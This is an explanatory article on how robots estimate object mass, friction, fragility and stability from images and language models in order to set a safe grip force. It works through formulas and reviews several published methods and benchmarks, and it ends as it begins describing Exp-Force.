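# Estimating mass, fragility, stability and deformability for safe robot manipulation

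## How weight, strength and balance limit what a robot may do with an object

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and placing objects. A robot that handles many different objects has no data sheet for most of them. From a camera image and perhaps the object's name, its software has to estimate how heavy the object is, how much squeezing it can survive and whether it will stay upright after release. If these estimates are wrong, the object can slip, fall, break, crumple, tip over or spill. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, classes picking items of varying fragility and weight as a task that robots already do commercially, in warehouses. The robot has to adapt its grip because a bag of potato chips withstands less force than a cardboard box. Outside such controlled settings,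 most manipulation tasks are still done only in the laboratory.

A robot arm with a two-finger gripper might have to move an opaque drink bottle from a table to a shelf. Before the fingers touch the bottle, the software chooses how hard they will press, how fast the arm will lift and swing, and a spot on the shelf where the bottle should stay upright. Speed matters because a quick start adds to the load on the grip. All three choices depend on whether the bottle is full, which the camera cannot show. A grip strong enough for a full bottle may buckle an empty one, and a light knock on the shelf will topple an empty bottle.

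### From a picture to a movement

The software increasingly relies on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text; shown the bottle, it might reply that half a litre of water weighs 500 grams. A policy is the trained model or program that chooses a robot's movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. As *Physical AI* (2026) explains, a VLA takes the same inputs as a VLM, so developers can start from a finished VLM and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The resulting policy can inherit what the VLM learned from billions of captioned web images. A current example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, presented in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) as the company's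 most capable VLA. General-purpose models that are not VLAs can also control a robot. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), such models wrote controller code in some tests and steered a ready-made policy in others.

A robot can use explicit estimates of an object's properties to decide how hard to grip it. In *DeliGrasp* (Xie, Valentini and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads a description such as "paper cup filled with water" and estimates the cup's mass, friction and springiness. A conventional controller then closes the gripper until the contact force reaches a value calculated from those estimates. If the cup falls, an engineer can check which estimate was wrong.

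A VLA usually goes from pixels to motion without an explicit estimate of the object's weight. What it has learned about eggs and walnuts shows only in how the arm and fingers move. It also controls force indirectly. In *ManiPhysicsBench*, a benchmark for damage to objects, Park, In and colleagues (2026) point out that current VLAs command how far the gripper should close. Force arises because the object stops the fingers short of the commanded position. In the benchmark's simulated grippers, each millimetre of shortfall per finger produces roughly one newton (N), about the weight of a 100-gram object. To press with 8 N, the policy therefore has to command each finger to a point about 8 mm inside the bottle's surface.

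### The smallest force that holds

Two flat jaws do not carry an object from below. They press on its sides, and friction does the lifting. The friction coefficient, written μ, is the ratio of the largest sideways force a contact can resist to the force pressing it together. If each finger presses with grip force F, each contact can hold up to μF against sliding, and the two together hold 2μF. Gravity pulls down with mg, the mass times 9.81 m/s². If the arm also accelerates the object upward at a rate a, Newton's second law requires a further upward force of ma, and friction has to supply that as well. The object stays put as long as 2μF is at least m(g + a). The minimum grip force per finger is therefore

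F = m(g + a) / (2μ)

Studies define grip force differently. Xie and colleagues use the same reasoning but let F stand for the sum of the forces from both fingers, so the 2 disappears. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of choosing grip force from a photograph, also uses the sum, while Park and colleagues count each jaw separately. Comparing forces across papers without checking which definition each uses can lead to an error of a factor of two.

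The bottle might weigh 25 g empty and 525 g with half a litre of water. If the friction coefficient is 0.4 and the arm accelerates upward at 2 m/s², the empty bottle needs 0.025 × 11.81 / 0.8, or about 0.4 N per finger, and the full one needs 0.525 × 11.81 / 0.8, or about 7.8 N. The full bottle needs about 21 times as much force, although the two photographs are identical. Shang and colleagues cite empty and full opaque bottles as a case where a method that works from a single image cannot avoid error.

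The formula also limits how quickly the arm can accelerate with a given grip force. If the software caps the force at 7 N to protect the plastic, the full bottle can accelerate upward at no more than about 0.9 m/s². A grip of 6.4 N can only just hold the bottle still, and with any less it slides out however slowly the arm moves. Sideways acceleration adds less load. Han (2026), in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects*, treats the vertical and horizontal loads on the contact as the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with the total load as the longest side. By that rule, accelerating sideways at 2 m/s², along the finger surfaces, adds about 2% to the load of a bottle at rest, while accelerating upward at the same rate adds 20%.

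This assumes that the fingers press equally on flat vertical sides, with the bottle's centre of mass in line between them. A grip off to one side adds a twisting load, which raises the minimum grip force. The review *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* gives the same rule for human fingers, load divided by friction coefficient, and adds that people inevitably grip somewhat harder than it requires, which leaves room for such effects.

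### The largest force the object survives

A robot cannot make a grasp safe simply by squeezing harder, because too much force damages the object. The damage threshold is the smallest force at which a given grasp breaks the object or permanently deforms it. The damage may be a cracked shell, a lasting dent in fruit or a buckled thin wall. The safe force range lies between the minimum grip force and the damage threshold.

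Park and colleagues calculated the minimum force needed to lift various everyday objects and the force that would damage them. For the damage limit, they took material strengths from published measurements and simulated two padded jaws closing on each object with increasing force until the material failed. Per finger, an egg needs 0.425 N to lift and fails at a median of 5.05 N. A walnut needs 0.098 N and withstands 63.5 N, while a small paper cup needs 0.011 N and withstands 1.79 N. The team says its damage predictions still need checking on physical robots. The egg's upper limit is 12 times its lower one. That is a smaller factor than the one separating the two bottles, so a weight error as large as mistaking a full bottle for an empty one would put the grip force outside the egg's range. The paper cup's upper limit is about 160 times its lower one, but it is still below 2 N. The gripper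 that Xie and colleagues used presses with 4 N by default, which is too much for this cup even if the two fingers share it.

When both ends of the force range are known, Park and colleagues set their target force at the midpoint. Xie and colleagues aim for the bottom of the range and leave lifting acceleration out of the calculation, because they would rather let an object slip than deform it.

Sometimes any grip strong enough to hold an object will also damage it. The paper cup in the *DeliGrasp* experiments weighs 3.6 g empty and 106 g with water in it. With the friction coefficient of 0.33 assumed in *DeliGrasp*, the filled cup needs about 1.6 N per finger to be held still, and about 1.9 N if the arm accelerates it upward at 2 m/s². The simulated cup fails at 1.79 N. They are different cups, so the comparison only illustrates how a safe range of force can exist for a slow lift and vanish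 for a fast one. When no safe force exists, the robot has to move more gently, grip a stronger part of the cup, use fingertips with more friction or support the cup from underneath.

The range also determines whether the robot needs to know if the bottle is full. As a crude rule, the robot could grip every bottle as though it were full, which works if an empty one survives 7.8 N. Some would, since Park and colleagues put the median damage force of a small Yakult drink bottle at about 17 N. Their figure for a plastic portion cup is 1.6 N. With walls that weak, no single force suits both the empty and the full container, so the robot has to find out which one it is holding.

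### Why touch does not replace the first guess

When people lift an object, they predict how much grip force it needs and tighten by reflex if it slips. *Taxonomy based analysis of force exchanges during object grasping and manipulation* describes experiments in which people's grip force rose in step with the load, with no lag, as they lifted an object. The prediction draws on earlier handling of objects, and a few trials are enough to form it. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the reflex raises grip force about 74 milliseconds after a tiny slip. A robot with sensors in its fingertips could start gently and tighten when it feels a slip, instead of estimating the force beforehand, but it would always tighten late.

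A robot hand can tighten its grip on a slipping object as quickly as a human hand can. In the *SlipSense* (2026) trials, four operators pulled 100 times on ten unfamiliar objects held by a robot hand. The sensors detected every slip, and grip force peaked about 50 ms after detection. The hand kept hold of the object in 95 trials. In the other five, the tightening motion pushed a cable out from between the fingers.

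The longer a robot takes to react to a slip, the farther the object moves. An object that loses all support falls about 1 cm in 50 ms, 5 cm in 100 ms and nearly 80 cm, about the height of a table, in 400 ms. Usually some friction remains, so the object slides more slowly. Ayral, Aloui and Grossard (2026), in *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping*, detected slip within about 20 ms on a test bench. In their working prototype, recording and transmitting the signals increased the detection time to between 100 and 400 ms, and in the trials they describe the object travelled 3 to 20 mm before the fingers stopped it. They expect an integrated version to respond in about 30 ms. A slip of 20 mm hardly matters for a bottle gripped around the middle, but it is the full length of the grip on a bottle held by its cap.

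Starting gently also means lifting slowly. The gripper in *FORTE* (2025) starts with a force of 0.25 N and rises at 5 mm per second while it checks for slip. Shang and colleagues used the same kind of lift to measure the minimum grip force needed to hold each of 129 objects. Raising each object 5 cm took ten seconds. The method failed for ten of them, including a drill and a lotion bottle, and a person had to steer the robot instead.

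A robot that grips an egg too weakly can tighten its grip if it notices in time, but it cannot repair an egg it has crushed. A controller that starts with a low force therefore depends entirely on detecting slip, while one that starts with a high force risks damaging the object. For these reasons, Shang and colleagues argue for estimating the force before contact and then using touch for fine adjustment.

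Some recent controllers, however, need no prior knowledge of the object. *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* (2026) describes one that searches for the smallest force that gives a stable grasp, using force sensing alone. Han's method looks for both the lower and upper limits of grip force. The gripper closes until each finger registers light contact, then squeezes a little more to measure stiffness, stopping if the object starts to deform too far. After the lift, it loosens its grip until the object begins to slip, which marks the lower limit. It then tightens slowly and checks whether the object still resists as much as expected. If not, the material is yielding. The method handled objects as different as raw tofu and rocks.

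The method still relies on a guess that stiffer objects need a firmer hold, so it increases the force for the first lift with the measured stiffness. It also assumes that mass and stiffness lie within known bounds. It would grip a heavy, soft bag of rice too weakly and have to rely on slip detection to avoid dropping it. Probing for the upper limit can also damage the object. Han notes that in thin sheet material such as cardboard, the drop in resistance coincides with permanent deformation, so the robot may deform the object permanently while finding its limit.

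These controllers do show that the guess can be rough if the robot has good touch sensors and time to probe, but not every robot has such sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges recalls visiting Physical Intelligence, whose robots had beaten several of the challenges, and learning that its robots have no force sensing and work entirely from vision. A robot like that can't feel an object slipping, so it has to rely mostly on what it infers from the image.

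### What belongs to the object and what does not

Mass is a property of the object and its contents, so the full bottle weighs 525 g in any gripper. A model can learn typical masses from product listings without any robot data.

Friction depends on both surfaces in contact. *The influence of visual and haptic material information on early grasping force* describes how skin moisture changes the coefficient of friction, so a glass is more slippery in a dry hand than in a slightly damp one. A robot's fingertip material also affects the coefficient. Xie and colleagues assumed a cautious 0.33 for their rigid gripper, and Park and colleagues used 0.12 for an ice cube between the jaws. Shang and colleagues, whose soft fingers bend around an object, found that most of their objects behaved as if the coefficient were well above 1. The table applies these values to the bottle, still with an upward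 acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Contact | Friction coefficient | Empty bottle, N per finger | Full bottle, N per finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw on ice | 0.12 | 1.2 | 25.8 |
| Rigid gripper, cautious value | 0.33 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Worked example above | 0.40 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Soft fingers, low end for most objects | 1.00 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

Changing the gripper's fingers can cut the force needed to hold the same full bottle to a third. A model therefore needs information about both the bottle and the fingers to predict a grip force, and forces recorded with one gripper cannot be applied unchanged to another.

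The damage threshold, too, depends on both the object and the gripper. Soft pads spread the load over a larger area. The location and direction of the force also matter, so Park and colleagues compute a separate threshold for every grasp. For their plastic portion cup, the threshold depends strongly on where the jaws make contact.

Stability depends on the object and its surroundings. An object at rest tips over once its centre of mass passes beyond the edge of its base. For a bottle, the height of that centre changes with how full it is. The shelf may also slope or shake, and the arm may brush against nearby objects as it withdraws. A bottle that is stable on a level shelf can fall over on a moving tray, even if the bottle and the grip are the same, so the robot has to assess the surface as well as the bottle when choosing where to put it down.

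## Mass: estimating weight from images

Mass is the amount of matter in an object, measured in kilograms. Strictly, weight is the force of gravity on that mass, but the two are proportional and robotics researchers often use the words interchangeably. Mass is different from size, since a balloon can be bigger than a brick but lighter. It is also different from density, which is mass per unit of volume. A steel needle is denser than a wardrobe but far lighter. Objects with the same total mass can also distribute it differently. A hammer and a bag of sugar may both weigh a kilogram, but most of the hammer's mass is at one end, so a gripper holding the handle has to resist a twist as well as a load. Researchers mostly score estimates of total mass, so a good score doesn't show that a model can estimate how the mass is distributed.

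### What a photograph leaves open

Mass equals volume times density, and a photograph shows neither directly. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Guided Visual Mass Estimation from a Single RGB Image*, point out that many pairs of volume and density fit the same picture. A large hollow object and a small solid one can look identical but differ greatly in mass.

The first difficulty in estimating mass from an image is that the object's scale is unknown. *image2mass* (2017), by Standley, Sener and colleagues, notes that a photograph of a toy car may be indistinguishable from one of a real car. Errors in size also produce larger errors in mass, because volume depends on all three dimensions. If a model overestimates length, width and height by 10% each, its mass estimate will be about a third too high. Standley and colleagues therefore gave their system the object's dimensions along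 with its picture. *Learning to Weigh Waste* (2026) reports that a successor, Image2Mass++, was much less accurate without those dimensions.

Even when an object's outside dimensions are known, the thickness of its walls is a guess. If plastic is assumed to be as dense as water, a plastic ball 10 cm across weighs about 520 g if it is solid and about 60 g if it is a shell 2 mm thick. Thickening the shell to 4 mm nearly doubles its mass without changing its appearance. The contents are hidden too, as with the opaque bottle, though a model can learn that milk cartons on a supermarket shelf are usually full.

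### A score that treats too heavy and too light alike

Standley and colleagues recommended a score that most later studies have adopted. It divides the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of half or double the true mass scores 0.5. The score is usually called "minimum ratio error", which is confusing because higher is better.

Unlike percentage error, the ratio doesn't favor low estimates. An estimate can be at most 100% too low but any amount too high, so a model can reduce its average percentage error by consistently underestimating. The ratio also keeps a few heavy objects from dominating the average, as they would if researchers measured errors in kilograms.

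For a robot, though, it matters whether the estimate is too low or too high. The minimum grip force is proportional to mass, so if friction and acceleration are known, an estimate that scores 0.8 leads to either 20% too little force or 25% too much. The egg needs 0.425 N per finger to lift and breaks at about 5 N. With the low estimate, the robot presses with 0.34 N and the egg slips; with the high one, it presses with 0.53 N and lifts the egg safely. For a paper cup full of water, the high estimate can be dangerous too. If the cup needs 1.6 N and its walls fail at 1.79 N, 25% extra force brings the grip to 2.0 N and crushes it.

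An engineer could add a safety margin by multiplying every calculated force by 1.25, which is enough to correct for a low estimate that scores 0.8. But if the estimate was already too high by the same factor, the grip force is 1.56 times the minimum, which the egg survives easily and the cup does not.

To choose the margin, the engineer needs to know how often the model underestimates mass, and by how much. An average ratio of 0.8 doesn't show this. For example, eight estimates that score 0.95 and two that score 0.2 average 0.8, even though those two are wrong by a factor of five. Reporting estimated mass divided by true mass for each object would provide this information.

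### From product listings to 3D reconstructions

To train the image2mass system, Standley and colleagues collected pictures, dimensions and weights for about 3 million Amazon products, then discarded all but about 150,000 because listings often show the wrong number of items or give impossible weights. One neural network estimated the object's thickness at each point of the picture. Two others used this thickness map and the listed dimensions to estimate volume and density, which the system multiplied to estimate mass.

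The system scored 0.675 on photographs of 56 household objects, and about 77% of its estimates were within a factor of two of the true mass. Four people who had practised the task and knew each object's dimensions also had a median score of 0.675. Taking the median of their guesses for each object raised the human score to 0.754, so the photographs and dimensions contained more information than the system extracted. The system underestimated the mass of a car battery, which is full of lead, and overestimated that of an axe apparently made of plastic.

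Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Property Understanding from Language-Embedded Feature Fields*, dispensed with training on weighed objects and relied on a language model's general knowledge of materials. Their method, NeRF2Physics, uses about 30 photographs from around the object:

1. It fits a neural radiance field, a network that can reproduce the object's appearance from any angle, and extracts points on the visible surface.
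2. A captioning model describes one of the photographs in words.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads the caption and lists five materials the object might contain, with a density and a typical thickness for each.
4. CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a phrase, compares the image around each surface point with the five material names. The better a material matches, the more its density and thickness count at that point.
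5. The software multiplies density, thickness and surface area, adds up the results over the whole object, and applies a correction factor that the researchers tuned on other objects.

The surface area comes from the photographs, but the thickness is a language model's estimate based only on one caption of the object. The estimate still helps. When Zhai and colleagues removed it and treated the interior as solid, the method consistently overestimated mass, and its score on a set of validation objects fell from 0.609 to 0.552.

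The main test used 100 products from ABO-500, a set of 500 Amazon products, many of them furniture. NeRF2Physics scored 0.552. The image2mass system scored lower, at 0.341, partly because these objects were larger than those in its training data. Zhai and colleagues also describe two characteristic failures, each of which substituted a much denser material for the real one. In the first, the captioning model labeled a wooden box as a brick, so the language model proposed sand and concrete. In the second, the caption was correct, but CLIP matched a black plastic cart to steel because black paint looks the same on both materials.

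*PUGS* (Shuai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph directly to a vision-language model instead of giving it a caption. It uses Gaussian splatting to represent the object as a cloud of small, soft-edged ellipsoids. Because the ellipsoids cover only the surface, the method also asks the model for the object's "pure volume", its volume excluding hollow space, and rescales the result to match. If the method assigns one density to the whole object, the reconstructed shape does not affect the mass estimate, which is the model's volume estimate multiplied by its density estimate.

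PUGS scored 0.576 on the full ABO-500 set, against 0.564 for NeRF2Physics. This small advantage may not be reliable. When another team, Yokomizo and colleagues, ran the published PUGS code on Amazon products, it did worse than NeRF2Physics.

Fitting the radiance field alone takes about eight minutes per object on a data-centre graphics processor, too long for a robot facing a bin of unfamiliar items. *PhysVGGT* (Paul, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed this delay by training a network on 8,213 household products to estimate mass from a single picture in 0.13 seconds. The network predicts mass directly from its internal representation of the object's shape rather than multiplying a volume by a density, because errors in the two would compound. It set a new best result for mass on ABO-500. It also predicts friction, so its output can be used directly in the formula for minimum grip force.

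Volume seems to matter more than material, since knowing that an object is metal is of limited use without knowing how much metal there is. Lee and colleagues built a single-image system with separate inputs for 3D shape, material and general appearance, then retrained it with some of them missing. On the image2mass test products, shape alone scored 0.587, material alone 0.437, and all three together 0.647.

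### Asking a vision-language model for the number

The simplest method is to show a VLM a picture of the object and ask what it weighs. Small models did this poorly. Lee and colleagues photographed a 24-gram household object from several angles and asked LLaVA, an open VLM, for its weight. In one set of five pictures, LLaVA estimated 12.3 kg for two and 1 g for the other three. A robot that relied on those estimates would crush the object or fail to pick it up, depending on the camera angle.

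Larger models do much better. In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini models on objects of a size that robots grip. Their dataset, VisPhysQuant, contains about 300 videos of everyday objects, filmed from all sides with a phone that also measures distance by laser. They weighed nearly all the objects on a precise digital scale. The masses range from about 1 g to 5 kg with a median of 80 g, whereas the median in the Amazon collection behind ABO-500 is 12.7 kg, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

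Without aids, a VLM tends to estimate mass as a person would. For a pair of kitchen tongs, one model took a typical length of 25 to 30 cm from memory rather than measuring it, calculated a volume of roughly 100 cubic centimetres, assumed a density between those of nylon and silicone, and estimated the mass at 120 g. PhysQuantAgent tries to fill such gaps by letting the VLM choose from three visual aids before it gives an estimate. The first draws a box around the target object so that the model does not include its neighbours. The second marks the object's measured width and height on the image. The third uses an image generator to draw the object cut open. The table gives the average ratio for each aid used alone.

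| Visual aid | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.778 |
| Box around the object | 0.747 | 0.806 |
| Measured width and height | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Generated cross-sections | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Every aid helped both models, but moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro helped more than any aid did. Measured dimensions were the most useful aid for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the least useful for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perhaps the newer model already estimates size well from the surroundings, but the gaps between aids are small and, with about 300 objects, could also be due to chance. Recent VLMs beat NeRF2Physics on this dataset even without aids. They were most accurate with five to ten video frames and slightly less accurate with more.

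The aids also introduce errors. Laser light can pass through glass, so the phone may measure the distance to whatever stands behind a drinking glass. The software calculates real width from width in the image multiplied by distance, so a glass that seems farther away also seems bigger. If the glass is 40 cm from the camera and the laser registers 50 cm, each dimension comes out 25% too large and the estimated volume almost doubles. The image generator sometimes drew contents that did not exist, which also made the object seem heavier. Both errors raise the weight estimate, which increases the risk that the robot will crush a thin drinking glass rather than drop it.

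Yokomizo and colleagues also used the estimated mass to set the motor current of a robot arm's gripper. In their demonstration, NeRF2Physics's estimate was too low and the arm failed to lift the object, while PhysQuantAgent's estimate produced a firm enough grip. This shows that grip force can be set from an estimated mass, but not how often the method would fail.

Explicitly measuring shape can still give better mass estimates than a newer general-purpose model. *PhysGraph* (2026) compared GPT-5 with a system that divides each object into parts, assigns them materials and measures their volume from depth images. On 25 simulated objects, from small appliances to furniture, the measuring system had lower errors on every metric, including the ratio. *PhysGraph* attributes the gap to the difficulty of judging volume from flat pictures.

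### Containers that change weight

Unlike a wrench, a cup varies in weight depending on what is in it. *Visual Affordance Prediction* (2025), a survey of how robots perceive what they can do with objects, counts containers as harder to perceive than tools partly for this reason. This matters most when a person hands a robot a drink, because the robot has to take the full weight as the person lets go.

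The CORSMAL project built a benchmark for estimating the properties of containers that people hand to a robot, described in *The CORSMAL benchmark for the prediction of the properties of containers* (Xompero, Donaher and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recorded 12 people handling 15 cups, drinking glasses and food boxes. Each container was empty, half full or 90% full, and the contents were water, rice or pasta. In each of the 1,140 recordings, a person pours the contents in or shakes the container, then offers it to a robot arm. Four cameras and eight microphones capture the scene. The researchers kept six containers out of the training data for testing.

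A system calculates the mass of the contents, the "filling mass", by multiplying three estimates:

filling mass = fill level × capacity × density of the contents

A half-full 500 ml glass, for instance, holds 0.5 × 500 ml × 1 g/ml, or 250 g of water. An error in any one factor causes the same percentage error in the result.

The microphones were far more useful than the cameras for identifying the contents and judging the fill level. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best sound-based method scored 97 for contents and 81 for fill level. A baseline that used only a camera reached 23 and 47 at best, while random guessing scored 24 and 38. From its best viewpoint, the camera baseline labelled 81% of the empty containers half full. That baseline is a small, older image classifier, and a current VLM would probably do better with clear glasses, but no camera can see the level inside a closed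 cardboard box. Sound-based methods need someone to pour the contents or shake the container, so they can't estimate what is in a carton that was filled yesterday and is sitting untouched on a shelf.

Estimating capacity does depend on vision, and was the weak point, with a best score of 67. *Top-1 CORSMAL Challenge 2020 submission* (Iashin, Palermo and colleagues, 2020) combined sound with several camera views and got the best score for filling mass, 65. If every estimate had been equally far off, that score would correspond to an error of about 43%. For the 250 g of water in the example, that could mean an estimate of 140 g or 360 g.

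This score also treats overestimates and underestimates differently. It shrinks exponentially as the relative error grows, and an underestimate can never be more than 100% wrong. A system that judged a full glass to be almost empty would still score about 37 points, while one that guessed four times the true mass would score 5. For an empty container, any guess substantially above zero scores almost nothing. The scoring therefore favours systems that guess low, even though a robot that underestimates the mass of a full glass can let it slip.

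The benchmark leaves out the mass of the container itself. *Container Localisation and Mass Estimation with an RGB-D Camera* (2022) estimates this mass using a single camera that records colour and depth.

### Hidden contents and honest ranges

Current VLMs struggle to compare objects when the relevant property is hidden, such as the amount of liquid in an opaque bottle. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed five people handling objects while wearing a head-mounted camera and a glove with pressure sensors. They then asked four VLMs, including Claude Opus 5, to compare pairs of clips, for example to pick the bottle that holds more liquid. On average, the models were right 66.4% of the time when the answer was visible, as with a transparent bottle, and 49.8% of the time when it was hidden, where chance is 50%. The hidden properties also included softness and the tightness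 of a cap, so the 49.8% figure does not measure weight judgments alone.

The questions required an answer, and three of the four models picked the second clip in 71% to 82% of the hidden comparisons, although the correct answers were evenly divided. A robot controller that receives only the answer cannot tell whether it reflects a judgement or a bias toward the second clip. Zhai and colleagues had trouble getting an older model, GPT-4V, to estimate mass at all, because it kept responding that it lacked information. That response is better than a numerical estimate when the object is a sealed carton.

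When Zeng and colleagues added a written summary of the glove's touch readings to the video, accuracy on the hidden properties rose to 62.9%. Removing the video raised accuracy further, to 68.7%.

Vision can still narrow the range of possible masses. It can usually identify the object and its likely material, and with a distance measurement it can give the outer dimensions. For an opaque drinks carton, that is enough to estimate its mass both empty and full. Most of these systems discard such a range. NeRF2Physics, for example, gets a range of densities from its language model and uses the midpoint. For the carton, the midpoint would be the mass when half full, and a grip calculated for that mass is too weak if the carton is full. A controller given both ends of the range could check whether one grip works for both, and trigger a short test lift if not.

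## Slip: choosing a grip force before touching the object

An object slips when it slides along the fingers that hold it. Often only part of the contact surface slides at first, while the rest still sticks. *FORTE* distinguishes this incipient slip from gross slip, in which the whole contact surface slides.

Predicting whether an object will slip requires an estimate of friction as well as mass. Halving the friction coefficient raises the minimum grip force as much as doubling the mass does. The coefficient depends on both the object and the fingers, so a glass that slides out of a steel jaw may sit firmly between rubber fingers.

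### What a picture cannot show about friction

People seem to judge friction by touch rather than sight. *The influence of visual and haptic material information on early grasping force* reports friction coefficients measured between one experimenter's fingertip and six materials. The averages ranged from 2.3 for a plastic film that looked like metal to 4.4 for coarse sandpaper. Two measurements on the same piece of acrylic gave 3.1 and 3.6, and the researchers warn that another person's finger could give very different values.

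Twelve volunteers then lifted half-kilogram steel blocks covered in these materials, first blindfolded and then with their eyes open. The volunteers gripped the slippery blocks harder even before the blocks left the table, and seeing the blocks made no strong difference. Earlier experiments had shown that people use sight to anticipate an object's weight, but the researchers concluded that for friction people rely mainly on what they feel as their fingers close.

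In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, Willemet, Roël and colleagues (2024) removed the visual clues. Their 20 volunteers lifted an object with glass sides that became more slippery when they vibrated at ultrasonic frequencies, too fast for anyone to feel. Eleven people adjusted their grip to the friction before lift-off, typically about a third of a second after first contact. Eight others squeezed hard enough from the start for either level of friction, and their grip force at lift-off was 3.4 N, compared with 2.6 N for the first group. A robot could use either method, but squeezing harder works only if the object can take the extra force.

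Friction can also change while an object is being held, for instance when condensation forms on a cold bottle. People tightened their grip when Willemet and colleagues lowered the friction during a hold, but did not loosen it when the researchers raised the friction.

Some robot systems get their information about friction from contact too. *Synchronized Online Friction Estimation and Adaptive Grasp Control for Robust Gentle Grasp* (2026) treats the friction coefficient as a spread of possible values and narrows it during the grasp using readings from a touch sensor. The paper explains that a robot often cannot know an arbitrary object's coefficient beforehand.

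In *FORCA*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a robot learn from failed attempts. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program for knocking a small cube across a whiteboard into a target area. The team then replaced the cube with a cylinder more than ten times as heavy, or the whiteboard with a wooden board. After each miss, the model used the recorded forces and the object's final position to revise the program, and within a few attempts the object reached the target again. This approach works for a cube, which survives being knocked too hard, but with a wine glass the first attempt has to be good.

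Other recent systems still estimate a friction coefficient before contact. *CoRAL* (2026) gives GPT-4o an image, the object's name and its estimated position, and prompts it for a mass and a friction coefficient to set up an internal physics model. Paul and colleagues' network predicts friction for every pixel of the object. Combined with the predicted mass, this gives a map of the grip force needed at each point, so the robot could choose where to hold the object as well as how hard. But a network with no information about the gripper must predict the same coefficient for a steel jaw and a silicone finger, so its map can be accurate for only one of them.

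### DeliGrasp: estimate the properties, then calculate

DeliGrasp, the 2024 method of Xie and colleagues, was an early attempt to get a grip force out of a language model's general knowledge. It works in four steps:

1. Image-recognition software finds the object from a short description, and a depth camera measures its width.
2. GPT-4 reads the description and fills in a form. Among other things, the form asks for the object's mass, its friction coefficient with the gripper, and its spring constant, which is the force needed to compress it by a given distance.
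3. A second prompt has GPT-4 turn the form into a short program. By default, the program divides the object's weight by the friction coefficient to get a target force.
4. The gripper closes to the object's width, then alternately squeezes a little further and raises its force until the contact force reaches the target. The spring constant sets the size of each increase.

All forces in this method are sums over both fingers. For an empty paper cup, GPT-4 estimated a mass of 10 g and a friction coefficient of 0.4, which gives a grip force of 0.25 N. For the same cup filled with water, it estimated 250 g and 0.6, which gives 4.1 N. Both mass estimates were more than twice the true values, but GPT-4 correctly estimated that the filled cup was heavier, and the robot lifted both cups in all ten attempts. The friction estimates make less sense, since water inside a cup does not change its outer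 surface. GPT-4 also had little basis for estimating friction, because the prompt stated the gripper's force limits and how far it opens, but not what its fingers are made of.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 12 items, from a 0.8 g paper airplane to a 900 g bag of rice, grasping each item ten times. A grasp failed if the object slipped or was damaged in a way specified beforehand, such as a crack, a crease or a spill.

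| Method | Successful grasps out of 120 |
|---|---|
| DeliGrasp | 96 |
| GPT-4 names the force directly | 84 |
| Start at 0.5 N and tighten on slip | 66 |
| Start at 1.5 N and tighten on slip | 61 |
| Close until contact force reaches 2 N | 39 |
| Close until contact force reaches 10 N | 38 |
| Close to the width measured by camera | 35 |
| Close with full force, 16 N | 34 |

No fixed force worked for every object. A 2 N grip crumpled the paper airplane and was too weak for the avocado, while a 10 N grip held most of the avocados but crushed the cups. The comparison with slip-based control is less informative because Xie and colleagues sensed slip through the gripper's motor current, which is much cruder than the dedicated sensors used in the original controllers. Their two slip-based controllers crushed every raspberry. The gripper in *FORTE*, which has purpose-built sensors in soft fingers,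 later lifted raspberries undamaged in all ten attempts.

Only three of DeliGrasp's 24 failures involved damage. The rest were slips, ten of them with the bag of rice. The team calculated that the rice needed at least 26.5 N, more than the gripper can deliver. However, this minimum, like all the others in the study, is based on an assumed friction coefficient of 0.33, which was probably too low. The calculated minimum for the avocado was 6.0 N, yet DeliGrasp aimed for 3.9 N and held it in nine of ten attempts, which requires a coefficient of roughly 0.5. Squeezing at full force also lifted the rice twice.

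More accurate mass estimates did not improve overall grasp success. GPT-4 overestimated mass by a factor of 2.5 on average. The team reduced this factor to 1.35 by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on comparisons between household objects and prompting it to name a lighter and a heavier object before answering. Successful grasps fell slightly, from 96 to 90. The overestimates had provided an unplanned safety margin. For a bag of noodles, the target force dropped from 12.3 N to 4.9 N, and the bag slipped more often.

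Accuracy mattered more for objects that differed from the typical example of their kind. The original method estimated 200 g for a 306 g avocado, even though the input described it as larger than usual, and the robot lifted it in only two of ten attempts. The fine-tuned model with the comparison prompt estimated 300 g, and the robot succeeded every time. With a 92 g wet sponge, the robot failed all ten attempts when the estimate was 20 g and all ten when it was 200 g, but succeeded nine times when it was 75 g.

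The second row of the table shows that GPT-4 did worse, and damaged objects somewhat more often, when it chose a grip force directly without first estimating the object's physical properties. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because mass is a common quantity that a language model can estimate fairly well. Grip forces for particular objects and grippers are far rarer in written text.

### Exp-Force: show the model some measured grasps

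Two years later, Shang and colleagues introduced Exp-Force, which asks a VLM for the grip force directly, but first shows it a few similar objects and the force each one needed.

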